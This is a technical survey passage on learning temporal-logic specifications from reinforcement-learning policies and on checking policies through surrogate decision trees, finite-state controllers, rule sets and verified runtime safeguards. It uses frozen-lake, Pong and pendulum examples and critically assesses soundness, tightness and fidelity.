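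Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, exclude both answers by adapting an idea that Avellaneda and Petrenko had used for state machines. The user supplies the accepted runs and a maximum size n. The program has to return a formula that meets two conditions:

1. It is true of every accepted run, and its size is at most n.
2. No other formula that meets condition 1 admits only some of the traces that this one admits, and nothing else.

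Condition 2 excludes "true" whenever a more restrictive formula of the permitted size fits the runs. The size limit excludes the list if writing it takes a formula larger than n.

The user's choice of n matters a great deal, because too low a limit gives a weak property and too high a limit brings back the overfitting. For runs A, C and D and a limit of 2, "F goal" meets both conditions, but so does "not goal", which only requires the robot to start somewhere other than the goal. Neither formula's set of traces contains the other's, so both remain valid under condition 2, and the program returns just one answer. At a limit of 3, "F goal" no longer qualifies, because "F G goal" (the robot is at the goal when the run ends) admits a strict subset of its traces. The overfitted list of arrival times has size 11, so limits of 11 or more allow it.

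One of the paper's two algorithms generates its own examples of rejected traces. It starts with the formula "true" and uses a solver to find another formula of permitted size that fits the accepted traces. If the new formula is strictly narrower than the current one, it replaces it, and the algorithm adds to the rejected examples a trace that only the old formula admits. If the new formula admits a trace that the current one excludes, the algorithm adds such a trace to the rejected examples, which eliminates the new formula. The algorithm stops when the solver finds no other formula. The other algorithm puts more of this comparison into the solver's constraints and was about three times as fast on average.

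To test both, Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 traces from each of 12 common formula patterns and tried to recover a formula at least as restrictive as the original. The faster algorithm succeeded for five patterns and the other for three. In the remaining cases, the learned formula allowed some traces that the original forbids. The faster algorithm also used a shortcut, so its formulas are not guaranteed to meet condition 2. Better algorithms would help only up to a point, because Gold proved in 1967 that no method can always identify the correct formula from accepted examples alone.

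They also applied the algorithms to simulated flights of a drone, described by yes-or-no features such as "low battery" and "glide". One learned formula, "(F glide) implies (G glide)", means that the drone either glides throughout or never glides. Another means that whenever the drone changes its yaw angle (its heading), it also changes its roll angle. This may result from how the aircraft turns rather than from its controller. Accepted traces aren't enough to tell which, because they record only the combined behaviour of the aircraft and its controller.

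### Training a policy for each candidate

Yuasa and colleagues use neither accepted nor rejected traces. Their program tries to find the training objective that would have produced a policy like the one they want to explain, which they call the target policy. The search has six steps:

1. The user supplies the atomic propositions. The program starts from a random formula of the form "F(...) and G(...)". Every proposition appears once, in one part or the other, with or without "not".
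2. The program converts the formula into an automaton, derives a reward from it, and trains several policies on that reward. Different policies can be equally good at the same task, so the program keeps the one whose choice of action is most random.
3. It samples 5,000 states and compares the new policy with the target in each. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all actions a of π(a | s) log(π(a | s) / π*(a | s)), where π is the new policy and π* the target. The divergence is zero if the two policies give every action the same probability. States in which the target strongly prefers one action get more weight in the average.
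4. It discards the formula if the trained policy earns almost no reward, since the environment then probably makes the formula impossible to satisfy.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for each neighbouring formula, meaning one that differs by a single change. The change may add or remove a "not", move a proposition between the two parts or between clauses within a part, or alter how "and" and "or" combine the clauses.
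6. It moves to the neighbour with the lowest divergence and continues from there. If no neighbour is an improvement, it tries a wider neighbourhood and then the neighbours of up to three runners-up before it stops. The whole search is then repeated from other random starting points.

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In a game of capture the flag on a ten-by-ten grid, the target policy controls a blue agent that tries to reach the red flag while a red agent defends its border. The four propositions describe whether an agent is close to a flag, to the other agent or to the blue territory. In the parking task, a car has to reach a parking spot without hitting a wall or another car, and the three propositions describe whether it is close to the spot, to a wall or to another car.

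| | Capture the flag | Parking |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate formulas | 640 | 96 |
| Searches that found the right formula | 2 of 10 | 3 of 8 |
| Candidates evaluated in each successful search | 8% and 10% | 29% to 38% |
| Candidates evaluated by a random walk before finding it | 66% | 67% |

Yuasa and colleagues conclude that their successful searches were about six times as efficient as a random walk in capture the flag, and about twice as efficient in parking. This overstates the method's efficiency, because a user who doesn't know the answer has to run all the searches and pick the best result. Counting repeats, the ten capture-the-flag searches together evaluated the equivalent of 83% of the candidates, and the eight parking searches evaluated more than two and a half times the full list of 96. Unless the parking searches shared their results, training one policy for each of the 96 formulas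 would have taken less computation.

Some of the results are also odd. All ten final divergences in capture the flag are below 0.0001, so policies trained on quite different formulas chose their actions with nearly the same probabilities. The 50,000 training steps may not have been enough to make them behave differently. One wrong formula, which requires the blue agent to leave its territory but not to reach the red flag, has a listed divergence of 1.46 × 10⁻⁸, lower than the 8.00 × 10⁻⁸ of the right one. Unless that is a misprint, the program would have returned the wrong formula. In the parking task, the right formula has a divergence of exactly zero, which would be surprising for two separately trained networks.

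The bigger limitation is that the researchers had trained both target policies on formulas from the list of candidates, so the list contained a correct answer for each policy, and they knew what it was. An ordinary policy may match none of the candidates, but the program will still return the nearest one. Every candidate also has to use every proposition, so any irrelevant proposition will appear in the explanation. Yuasa and colleagues warn that unsuitable propositions can make the explanations unreliable, and that many irrelevant ones can make the search require too much computation.

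Even a perfect match doesn't show that the policy's runs satisfy the formula. If someone trained a robot to satisfy "F goal and G not hole" on slippery ice, the search could correctly return that formula even though the robot still slides into holes. In the parking task, the second-best formula requires the car to eventually come close to the other car. Yuasa and colleagues think this describes the target policy's occasional collisions. The formula may be a useful hint for an engineer, but it would badly mislead anyone who took it to describe the policy's normal behaviour.

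### Separating good policies from bad ones

On slippery ice, the same policy can produce different runs, so sorting individual runs is an awkward way to describe it. In 2025, Roy and colleagues separated two groups of campsite policies with PriTL, a program that compares whole policies by how likely they are to behave in particular ways.

Fixing the policy in a Markov decision process leaves a Markov chain, in which each state has set probabilities of leading to each other state. The user gives PriTL one group of chains from good policies and another from bad ones. PriTL enumerates LTL formulas by size, and the program PRISM calculates the probability that each chain satisfies each formula. If the lowest probability among the good policies exceeds the highest among the bad ones by more than 0.05, PriTL returns the formula with a threshold halfway between the two. For example, if the lowest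 probability of avoiding the holes is 0.9 among the good policies and the highest is 0.6 among the bad ones, PriTL returns the property that "G not hole" holds with a probability above 0.75. If no single formula works, PriTL tries joining several with "and" or "or".

The researchers supplied three propositions for the frozen lake: a and b for two campsites, and "hole". They also chose the bad policies, by training them on tasks that left out part of the good policies' task. In this table, P > 0.76 means that the probability of the formula exceeds 0.76:

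| Task of the good policies | Task of the bad policies | Learned formula |
|---|---|---|
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a | P > 0.76 for "G not hole" |
| reach a, avoid holes | reach a, or only avoid holes | P > 0.76 for "not hole U a" |
| keep visiting and leaving a, avoid holes | end up staying at a, avoid holes | P > 0.5 for "G F not a" |
| reach both a and b, avoid holes | reach only one of them, avoid holes | P > 0.5 for "F a", and P > 0.99 for "F b" |

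The top row is the comparison described earlier. The good policies in the second row had the same task, but the bad group includes policies that avoid the holes and don't have to reach a destination, so the formula has to include the campsite as well. In the bottom two rows, all the policies had learned to avoid holes, and the formulas don't include them. The formula in the last row was the slowest to find, at 24 seconds. Pruning had reduced the number of formulas to check from 7,314 to 476.

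In another test, the bad policies came from earlier stages of training on the same task. They completed it with a probability between 0.5 and 0.9, compared with at least 0.95 for the good ones. One task was to visit campsite a and then campsite b. With ten policies, PriTL returned only a high probability of "F b". With more policies, it returned high probabilities of both "F a" and "F b", but never the order of the visits. The half-trained policies presumably failed by not reaching the campsites rather than by visiting them in the wrong order, so the order wasn't needed to tell good policies from bad. To get a formula that includes the order, a user would have to include some policies that visit b first.

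PriTL can also show that a difference is too small or too complicated to state in its language. Roy and colleagues compared two versions of a protocol in which parties A and B exchange secrets bit by bit. For small numbers of secrets, PriTL found that B was more likely to learn A's secrets first in one version than in the other. With more than ten secrets in total, it found no formula. Because the search is exhaustive, this means no single formula within the size and nesting limits separated the two versions by more than 0.05.

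All this requires a complete model of the closed loop as a finite Markov chain. In the lake experiments with different tasks, the chains for each comparison had only about 1,000 to 3,000 states in total, yet calculating the probabilities took nearly all of the running time. For a policy that acts on camera images, nobody has such a chain, so someone would first have to build a simpler model of what the policy does.

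## Replacing the policy with a decision tree, state machine or rule set

Most programs that check temporal formulas can't handle a large neural network directly. A common workaround is to build a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the network, and check the formulas on the surrogate. The surrogate may be a decision tree, a state machine or a list of rules, and people can also read it if it is small enough. A proof about the surrogate may not hold for the network, since the two may act differently in some states.

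### Training a decision tree to imitate a network

A decision tree maps a state to an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a ball is to the left of a paddle. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method for training such a tree to copy a network.

The obvious approach is to fit a tree to states and actions recorded from the network's runs, but the tree will make some mistakes, and a mistake can lead to a state that the network never visited. On dry ice, the example policy never takes the robot to cell 10, so a tree trained only on its runs would have no example for that cell. An earlier algorithm, DAgger, addresses this by letting the tree control the robot and recording the network's action for each state that the robot reaches.

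VIPER also takes into account that some mistakes cost more than others. It works as follows:

1. Record a batch of runs. The network controls the first batch, and the latest tree controls each later one.
2. Label every visited state with the action that the network would choose there, and add these examples to the earlier ones.
3. Draw a new training set from all the examples, choosing each with a probability proportional to the cost of the worst possible action in that state.
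4. Fit a tree to this training set with CART, a standard tree-fitting algorithm.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 a fixed number of times, test all the resulting trees, and keep the best.

The loss of reward in step 3 is V(s) − min Q(s, a), where the minimum is over all actions a. Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards. V(s) is the expected total reward from following the network from state s. For networks that output only a probability for each action, VIPER uses the logarithm of that probability as Q.

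Suppose each move of delay on dry ice reduces the reward for reaching the goal by 1%. At cell 8, the worst action is to move down into the hole, which loses the whole reward and gives the cell a weight of 0.97. At cell 0, the worst action is to bump into the edge, which wastes one move and gives the cell a weight of about 0.01. An example from cell 8 is therefore about a hundred times as likely to enter the training set as one from cell 0.

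Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show why counting a surrogate's mistakes is not enough to judge it. The original policy walks left along the corridor and turns down at the end to collect a prize. One surrogate copies every step to the left but misses the final turn, so it gets nothing. Another always goes right and collects a slightly smaller prize at the other end. The second surrogate is much better, even though it matches far fewer of the original policy's actions.

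They also proved that a version of their algorithm performs nearly as well as the network if its weighted training error is small. The proof assumes a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the evidence for VIPER itself comes from experiments.

### What VIPER's trees made it possible to prove

| Task | Nodes in the tree | Tree's reward | Network's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 |
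| Toy version of Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 |
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole on a cart) | 3 | 200 | 200 |
| Half-cheetah (a simulated running robot) | 9,757 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The rewards in the first three rows are the highest possible. DAgger needed a tree with 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, about ten times as many as VIPER. Bastani and colleagues also tried an older method that learns a tree without imitating a network. It reached a reward of only about 104 on cart-pole after 200,000 runs.

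The cart-pole tree has one question and two answers, so anyone can read it. Few people would read through 769 nodes, and the half-cheetah tree is hardly more readable than a network. The Atari tree also has an easier task than the network it copies, because it receives quantities such as the ball's position and velocity instead of the screen image. It therefore can't show how the network interprets the image.

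Bastani and colleagues had no model of how Atari Pong responds to the player's moves, so they couldn't prove anything about whole games. Instead, they calculated how far the inputs could change before the tree chose a different action. This distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 at five random states, and each calculation took under three seconds. The same calculation for a neural network, using the verification tool Reluplex, took between 12 seconds and 11 minutes at four of the states and had not finished after an hour at the fifth.

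They did have a model of the toy version, in which a single paddle guards the bottom of the screen and the other three sides are walls. They wanted to prove that the ball never gets past the paddle, wherever in the upper half of the screen it starts. Since a game can last forever, they tried to prove that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps. If it does, the same reasoning applies after each return, so the player never loses. The ball moves in straight lines and the tree only compares numbers with thresholds, so the claim can be written as linear inequalities. They then used the solver Z3 to search for a starting state that would violate the claim.

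The tree had a perfect score in testing, but Z3 found a case where it can lose. If the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. Bastani and colleagues fixed this either by adding a check at the top of the tree to select a safer action in the problem region, or by keeping the tree and making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved in under five seconds that the controller never loses.

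The original network did not make this mistake, so anyone who used the tree to explain the network would have learned about a weakness that only the tree had. Bastani and colleagues add that they could not know whether the network had other weaknesses.

The safety proof for cart-pole is narrower. It shows that a pole that starts almost upright stays close to upright for the first ten steps, under a linear approximation of the physics. A further aim was to prove that the cart and pole eventually come to rest, but neither the tree nor the network achieves this, because the reward only requires the pole to stay up. Another tree was therefore trained to imitate a conventional controller calculated from the physics, and it provably brings the system to rest from a small region around the resting position. This tree explains nothing about the network, which played no part in its training.

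### Checking any LTL formula on a grid of boxes

Bastani and colleagues devised a separate encoding for each property. In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) built surrogates that existing software can check against any LTL formula. They divide the state space into equal boxes and assign each box one action. To choose the action, they feed the network five random states from the box. If at least four produce the same action, the box gets that action. Otherwise, they draw five more. If the actions are continuous, such as forces, they take the average.

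They then calculate where the system could go in one step from each box. This region rarely lines up with the grid, so they treat every box it touches as a possible next state. This adds some moves that the real system can't make but omits none that it can. An LTL formula that is true of every path through the boxes is therefore also true of the system under the surrogate's control, but a violation may depend on one of the added moves.

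| System | Formula | Boxes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | G (angle between −90° and 90°) | 728 | proved in 5 seconds |
| Pendulum | G (angle < 0 implies F angular velocity > 0) | 728 | not proved |
| Four cars in a line | G (all gaps > 0) | 9,721 | proved in 154 seconds |
| Car climbing out of a valley | F (position > 0.5) | 1.2 million | proved in 45 minutes |
| Cart with a rotating arm | G (all four state variables between −2 and 2) | 1 million | proved for 24 steps only |

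Jin and colleagues attribute the failure in the second row to the added moves. For the last row, they stopped after a million boxes to limit the running time. The proofs also cover very few starting states, because each begins from a single small box. For the car in the valley, this box covers positions from −0.5 to −0.4999.

People would read the formula and use the surrogate only to check it, so it doesn't matter that a table of 1.2 million actions is too long to read.

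### State machines for policies with memory

A policy that sees only part of its surroundings may need to remember what has happened so far. Carr, Jansen and Topcu, in *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020), describe an agent that starts in one of three places that look identical to it. If it always goes up, it reaches its target with probability 1/3. Alternating between up and down raises the probability to at least 0.9, but requires the agent to remember its last move.

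Neural policies for such problems are usually recurrent, meaning the network passes a list of real numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. A finite-state controller also carries memory between steps, but only as one of a fixed number of memory nodes. One table gives its action (or a probability for each action) for every combination of memory node and observation, and another gives the next memory node. The alternating agent needs two nodes. In node 0 it goes up and switches to node 1, and in node 1 it goes down and switches back.

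Carr and colleagues convert a recurrent network into a finite-state controller by inserting a bottleneck that compresses the hidden state into B numbers and rounds each one to −1, 0 or 1. This allows at most 3^B different memories, or 27 if B is 3. They run the modified network, record which memory follows which, and fill in the controller's two tables. Combining the controller with a model of the environment gives a Markov chain, and the program Storm calculates how likely this chain is to satisfy a given LTL formula.

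If the probability is too low, the controller may have too little memory, or the network may need more training. To find out which, Carr and colleagues look at the states that matter most for the failure and measure how random the controller's choices are there. Nearly random choices suggest that the network needs more training, so they train it further on those states. If the choices are definite, they add memory by increasing B by one. In the example, the one-node controller always goes up and still fails, so they give it more memory.

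The largest test by Carr and colleagues was a grid on which a robot had to avoid fixed and moving obstacles until it reached a target ("not obstacle U target"). The model had about 160,000 states, and a controller with nine memory nodes succeeded with a probability of 0.98. On two of the six problems with near-optimal solutions for comparison, their figures show gaps of about 10% and 9%, so their report that the controllers come within 2% of the optimum is too favourable.

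The limit of 3^B grows quickly with B, and the user can't set the number of nodes directly. Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead train a second network to imitate the first, with a memory that can only be one of N nodes. The user chooses N. The method needs only a record of the original network's observations and actions, so it works whatever is inside that network. These are some of their results for controllers with three memory nodes:

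| Problem | States | Observations | Network's score | Controller's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 4,800 | 22 | 8.86 | 8.54 |
| Communication network | 117,000 | 3,700 | −12.56 | −12.71 |
| Interception | 130,000 | 21,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Evasion | 314,000 | 158,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Drone | 520,000 | 889 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The controller loses surprisingly little performance despite having so little memory. The first two scores are rewards, and the others are probabilities of reaching a target. The network's scores are estimates from 512 simulated runs, whereas a model checker calculated the controller's scores from the complete model.

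A controller with only three memory nodes can still be hard to read, because its tables need an entry for every combination of node and observation. For the evasion problem, that could mean 474,000 entries. The small number of nodes shows that the task needs little memory, but most of the policy's complexity is in how it responds to observations.

Hudák and colleagues found extraction harder when a single controller had to work in many versions of an environment. In one of these problems, the performance gap between the controller and the network widened as the network improved. A version of the surrogate with continuous memory kept up with the network, so the limit on memory nodes had caused the gap.

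### Extracting an exact state machine

A small state machine can sometimes reproduce the intended behaviour exactly. In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) trained small recurrent controllers to do arithmetic on a grid of symbols. At each step, the controller reads the symbol in one cell, writes a symbol there and moves to another cell. The training data included the moves of programs that the researchers had designed by hand, but not the programs' internal states.

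One controller learned binary addition from 25 examples with numbers of up to three digits, and made no mistakes in tests on 5,000-digit numbers. Another learned binary multiplication from 100 examples with numbers of up to five digits, and made no mistakes on 1,000-digit numbers. Controllers for decimal arithmetic did equally well but needed more examples.

To extract a state machine, the researchers run the controller on random inputs and collect its hidden states. They group hidden states that lie within a small distance of each other, then merge groups until each combination of group and input symbol leads to only one next group. If merging produces a contradiction, they halve the distance and start again. In one variant of the controller, the weights represent probabilities. They train this variant until nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, then take the most likely transitions.

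Papazov and colleagues give eight proofs that extracted machines make exactly the same moves as the hand-designed programs on every valid input, however long. Those programs have 11 states for binary addition, 32 for binary multiplication, and 15 for a universal program that can simulate any binary Turing machine. Testing on short inputs could not have established this equivalence. For example, they constructed a 14-state machine that matches the addition program on all numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones.

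The proofs apply to the extracted machines. They extend to the neural controllers only under an assumption that the researchers tested but didn't prove, for example that no further run would change the extracted machine. The researchers also had a known program to compare each machine with, which most trained policies don't have.

### Rules learned from recorded decisions

A rule set lists the conditions under which a policy takes each action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) learn such rules from an agent's recorded decisions, using inductive logic programming to search for logical rules that fit a set of examples. A person first chooses the features that the rules may mention. Each recorded decision is one example, and the rules should produce the action the agent took, and no other, from the features of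 that state. The program ILASP looks for the shortest rules that do this.

In one test, two robots carried shelves around a simulated warehouse. Under one learned rule, in effect, a robot carrying nothing moves forward if a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north. Some rules are harder to read. Veronese and colleagues explain that one of the loading rules applies when the robot is one cell below a shelf, but the rule requires a shelf at distance zero to the east and south, which probably means that the robot is in the same cell as the shelf.

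They propose four measures for studying policies through such rules. Here is a small rule set for the frozen lake:

- Move down if there is a hole to the right.
- Move right if there is a hole below.
- Move right if the robot is at the bottom edge.

On run A, which crosses the lake without a slip, the policy moves down from cells 0, 4 and 9 and right from cells 8, 13 and 14. The four measures work like this:

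- Activation rate: of the times the policy took an action, the share in which the rules also produce it. The rules produce "right" all three times, a rate of 100%, but they produce "down" only at cell 4, a rate of 33%.
- Feature coverage: the share of all the conditions in the rules that use a given feature. Two of the three conditions here are about holes, so the coverage of "hole" is 67%.
- Syntactic distance: how differently two rule sets are written. For each action, divide the number of rules that the sets share by the number of different rules in the two sets together, and subtract the result from 1. Then average over the actions. If a second set replaces "the robot is at the bottom edge" with "the goal is in the robot's row", the distance is 0 for "down" and 2/3 for "right", so the average is 1/3.
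- Semantic distance: how differently two rule sets behave. The calculation is similar, but it compares what the sets produce in the same state, and it averages over states. The goal is in the bottom row, so these two sets always agree and their semantic distance is 0.

The activation rate does not count cases where the rules recommend an action the policy would not take. Adding the rule "move down", with no conditions, would raise the rate for "down" to 100%, even though the rules would then also recommend moving down into the hole from cell 8. Fidelity, the share of states in which a surrogate picks the same action as the policy, does count these errors if the surrogate has to pick a single action.

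In the warehouse, the overall activation rate rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. Veronese and colleagues present this as a sign that the rules increasingly match the policy, but a rate of 30% suggests that the final rules still miss most of the policy's decisions. (One of their definitions adds up the rates of the separate actions, so a perfect score would be above 100%.) The rate for loading a shelf rose the most, while the rates for movements stayed almost constant. Veronese and colleagues suggest that movements are harder to capture because a robot can replace one movement with others, such as three left turns for one right turn. The loading rules also transferred best to larger warehouses, so they are probably the most trustworthy part of the explanation.

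Another test was a game in which two agents try to stay close to a target and keep an opponent away from it. The two defenders had the same task, but the semantic distance between their rule sets was nearly as large as that between a defender's and the opponent's. Veronese and colleagues think the defenders had divided the work. They also found that distances kept changing after the reward had levelled off, and concluded that the policies were still changing. Both conclusions are plausible, but where the rules capture only a minority of a policy's decisions, some of the distance may come from the rule learning rather than the policies.

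These rules have no temporal operators, so they can specify when a robot picks up a shelf, but not that it eventually delivers the shelf. Veronese and colleagues suggest adding such operators in future work.

### A verified program as a safeguard

*An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) leaves the network in control and uses the surrogate as a safeguard that can override it. In the main example, a controller has to keep a pendulum upright. The surrogate is a short program that calculates the control action from the angle and the angular velocity, for instance as −12.05 × angle − 5.87 × angular velocity. A random search adjusts the two coefficients to bring the program's output close to the network's, with a large penalty for reaching unsafe states.

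The next step is to find a region of states with three properties:

1. It contains every permitted starting state.
2. It contains no unsafe state.
3. If the system is in the region and the program acts, the next state is also in the region.

Such a region is called an inductive invariant, and it proves that the program on its own would never reach an unsafe state. If the method can't find a single region for all the starting states, it covers them piece by piece, with a different formula for each piece, so the final program has several "if" branches.

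At runtime, the network proposes an action and a model of the environment predicts the next state. If the predicted state is inside the region, the system executes the network's action. Otherwise, it executes the program's action.

The system starts inside the region, which contains no unsafe states, and at each step either the network's action or the program's action keeps it there. A program that disagreed with the network in every state would be just as safe, although it might override the network more often or control the pendulum less well. The safety argument assumes that the model of the environment is accurate, or at least that its errors stay within the bounds the proof allows for.

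Zhu and colleagues tested the method on 15 control problems, with 1,000 runs of 5,000 steps each. The networks alone violated the safety condition in eight of the problems, and the safeguard prevented every violation. Four of the eight were:

| Problem | Violations by the network alone | Overrides | Steps to settle, network with safeguard | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 44 | 59 |
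| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 681 | 1,913 |
| Self-driving car | 61 | 236 | 146 | 514 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 694 | 1,135 |

The program alone took longer to settle in all 15 problems, which is a good reason to keep the network. For the pendulum, the safeguard overrode the network only 65 times in five million decisions. It was much more intrusive for the oscillator, where about a quarter of the overrides were unnecessary and the checks added 21% to the running time.

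The safeguard is also faster to replace than the network. When Zhu and colleagues made the pole in cart-pole 15 centimetres longer, they produced a new safeguard in about four minutes, while training a network of the size used in that experiment took at least 25 minutes.

For the pendulum, the safety condition was that it never leans more than 23 degrees from upright. The network and the safeguard together satisfy this condition, but the network alone violated it 60 times. The program is also an unreliable description of the network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it gives an intuitive idea of what the network does, such as pushing left when the pendulum is falling to the right, but they warn that the network may behave in ways the program doesn't capture. The final pendulum program is hard to read because it chooses between three formulas by evaluating fourth-degree polynomials with 13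 terms each.

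## What makes an extracted property faithful

An extracted property is sound if it holds on every run of the policy. A sound property can still describe the policy poorly, because it may also allow nearly any other behavior. A tight property rules out most of the behavior that the policy never produces.

### Soundness and tightness

Let U be the set of all traces possible in an environment under any policy. Let T be the set of traces that one particular policy can produce there, and let L(φ) be the set of traces in U that satisfy the formula φ.

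- φ is sound if T is a subset of L(φ), so that every trace the policy can produce satisfies φ.
- The tightness of φ is the share of the traces in U but outside T that violate φ.

On the frozen lake, these sets are small enough to count. With the propositions "goal" and "hole", a trace is a series of positions where neither is true, ending at the goal, in a hole or at the time limit. The robot can reach the goal on any move from the 6th to the 100th, which gives 95 possible traces, and can fall into a hole on any move from the 2nd to the 100th, which gives 99. Running out of time adds one more, for a total of 195. On dry ice, the example policy always produces the same trace, reaching the goal on the sixth move.

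| Formula | Traces that satisfy it | Tightness on dry ice | Sound on dry ice? | Sound on slippery ice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not goal | 195 | 0% | yes | yes |
| G not hole | 96 | 51% | yes | no |
| F goal | 95 | 52% | yes | no |
| X X X X X X goal | 1 | 100% | yes | no |

Every run on the lake satisfies "not goal", whatever the policy, so nobody can learn anything about this policy from it.

The last formula requires the robot to be at the goal after exactly six moves. No formula could be tighter on dry ice, but on slippery ice nearly every run violates it. Only three routes reach the goal in six moves, and the robot follows each with probability at most 1 in 729, so at most one run in 243 satisfies the formula.

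The slippery ice example also shows that soundness can be too strict a standard. The robot can bump into the left edge at cell 0 any number of times before it moves on, and it can then reach the goal or fall in. The policy can therefore produce all 195 traces, although some are very improbable, and the only sound formulas are those that are true whatever the robot does. A useful property of this closed loop has to include a probability, as did the formulas that separated the two groups of campsite policies.

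The percentages in the table depend on giving every trace the same weight. Real-valued signals have infinitely many possible traces, often with no natural way to weight them. Even without weights, one sound formula is tighter than another if it admits a strict subset of the other's traces.

### Fidelity over a whole run

Fidelity applies to surrogates. The fidelity of a surrogate σ to a policy π is the probability that σ(s) = π(s) for a state s drawn from a distribution D.

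Suppose a surrogate copies the lake policy everywhere except at cell 8, where it moves down instead of right. It matches the policy in 10 of the 11 cells from which the robot can move, so its fidelity is 91% if D weights each cell equally. If D weights cells by how often the policy visits them on dry ice, fidelity is 5 out of 6, or 83%. The surrogate falls into the hole at cell 12 on every dry-ice run. A surrogate whose only mistake is at cell 3 also has a fidelity of 91% over all cells, but it acts exactly as the policy does on dry ice because the robot never reaches that cell.

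Small disagreements also add up over a run. If a surrogate agrees with the policy on 99% of steps, and the disagreements are independent, the probability that it matches a whole 200-step run is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Agreement per step | 100 steps | 200 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 13% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

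Disagreements are rarely independent in practice, because they tend to occur in the same kinds of state. If agreement averages 99% over runs of 200 steps, every run could contain two disagreements, so that no run matches, or 1% of runs could disagree at every step while the other 99% match completely. Measuring the share of matching runs directly is therefore better.

A run that doesn't match may still satisfy the same formulas. At cell 9, a surrogate could move right instead of down and reach the goal through cells 10 and 14 in the same number of moves. Fidelity can therefore underestimate a surrogate as well as overestimate it.

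### When a proof about a surrogate carries over

If we reverse the example so that the surrogate moves right at cell 8 and the policy moves down, someone could correctly prove "G not hole" for the surrogate on dry ice, although the policy falls in every time. Tian, Zhi and colleagues make this objection to extracted decision trees in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*. Nothing guarantees that the tree and the network are equivalent, so results about the network are only "probably approximately correct".

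A proof about the surrogate carries over to the policy if both take the same action in every state the policy can reach. That condition is hard to meet when actions are real numbers, such as forces, but it is then enough for the two actions to stay close in every such state. Suppose a robot on a track has to stay within one metre of a marker. Its position x, measured from the marker, becomes x + u after action u, and the surrogate takes u = −0.5x, which halves the distance at each step. If the policy's action never differs from the surrogate's by more than 0.3 in this region, the next distance is at most 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 metres, so a robot that starts in the region always stays there. An average difference of 0.3 would not be enough, because the difference could still be 0.6 at the edge of the region, which could send the robot out to 1.1 metres.

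Samples can't establish such a bound, since they may miss the worst state. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how to prove one for circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly account for some behaviour on their own. Their method joins a circuit and the full network into one network with a shared input. A verification program then checks whether the two outputs can differ by more than a chosen tolerance anywhere in a continuous region of inputs. In their tests on image networks, even tiny changes to the input made circuits chosen by sampling disagree with the full network. The same construction should work for a surrogate that is a small network.

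A simulation relation is another way to transfer a proof. It pairs every state of the real closed loop with a state of a simpler model. Paired states must have the same labels, and for every step the real system can take, the model must have a step to a state paired with the real system's new state. Every real trace is then also a trace of the model, so any LTL formula that is true of all the model's traces is true of the policy's. The model may also have traces that the real system lacks, so a proof can fail on the model even when the formula is true of the policy.

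Jin and colleagues' grid of boxes comes close to this, but each box has a single action, chosen from samples. If they had allowed every action the network takes anywhere in the box, any formula they proved would have been true of the network itself. However, someone would have to verify the network's behaviour in each box.

Papazov and colleagues show that their controllers whose weights represent probabilities always take the same action as the extracted machine if μ > ε + 2ρ. Here ε is the furthest that the controller's hidden state drifts from the matching state of the machine, ρ is the largest rounding error in any output score, and μ is the smallest margin by which the right action's score exceeds the others. They tested but didn't prove that the drift stays this small. They also proved that no algorithm can calculate, for every pair of controllers of this kind, an input length up to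 which agreement guarantees agreement on all longer inputs, so longer tests would not settle the matter in general.

Tian and colleagues avoid the problem by changing the network before training. They divide the state space into boxes and add a layer that replaces the exact state with the boundaries of its box. The rest of the network calculates coefficients from these boundaries, and the action is a linear function of the exact state with those coefficients. All states in a box share the same coefficients, so the trained network is exactly equivalent to one linear formula per box, and anything proved about the formulas also holds for the network. Verification was up to 438 times as fast as for ordinary networks, with comparable performance on the tasks. The method doesn't help explain a network that has already been trained without this layer.

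### What sampling can establish

The simplest test of soundness is to record runs of the policy itself and check whether any of them violate the extracted formula. If the policy violates the formula on a fraction p of its runs, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. A tester who sees no violation in 3,000 runs can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, that the violation rate is at most about 0.1%. In general, n runs without a violation give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the violation rate.

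An upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate is still far from soundness, because at that rate a million runs would include about a thousand violations. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a violation.

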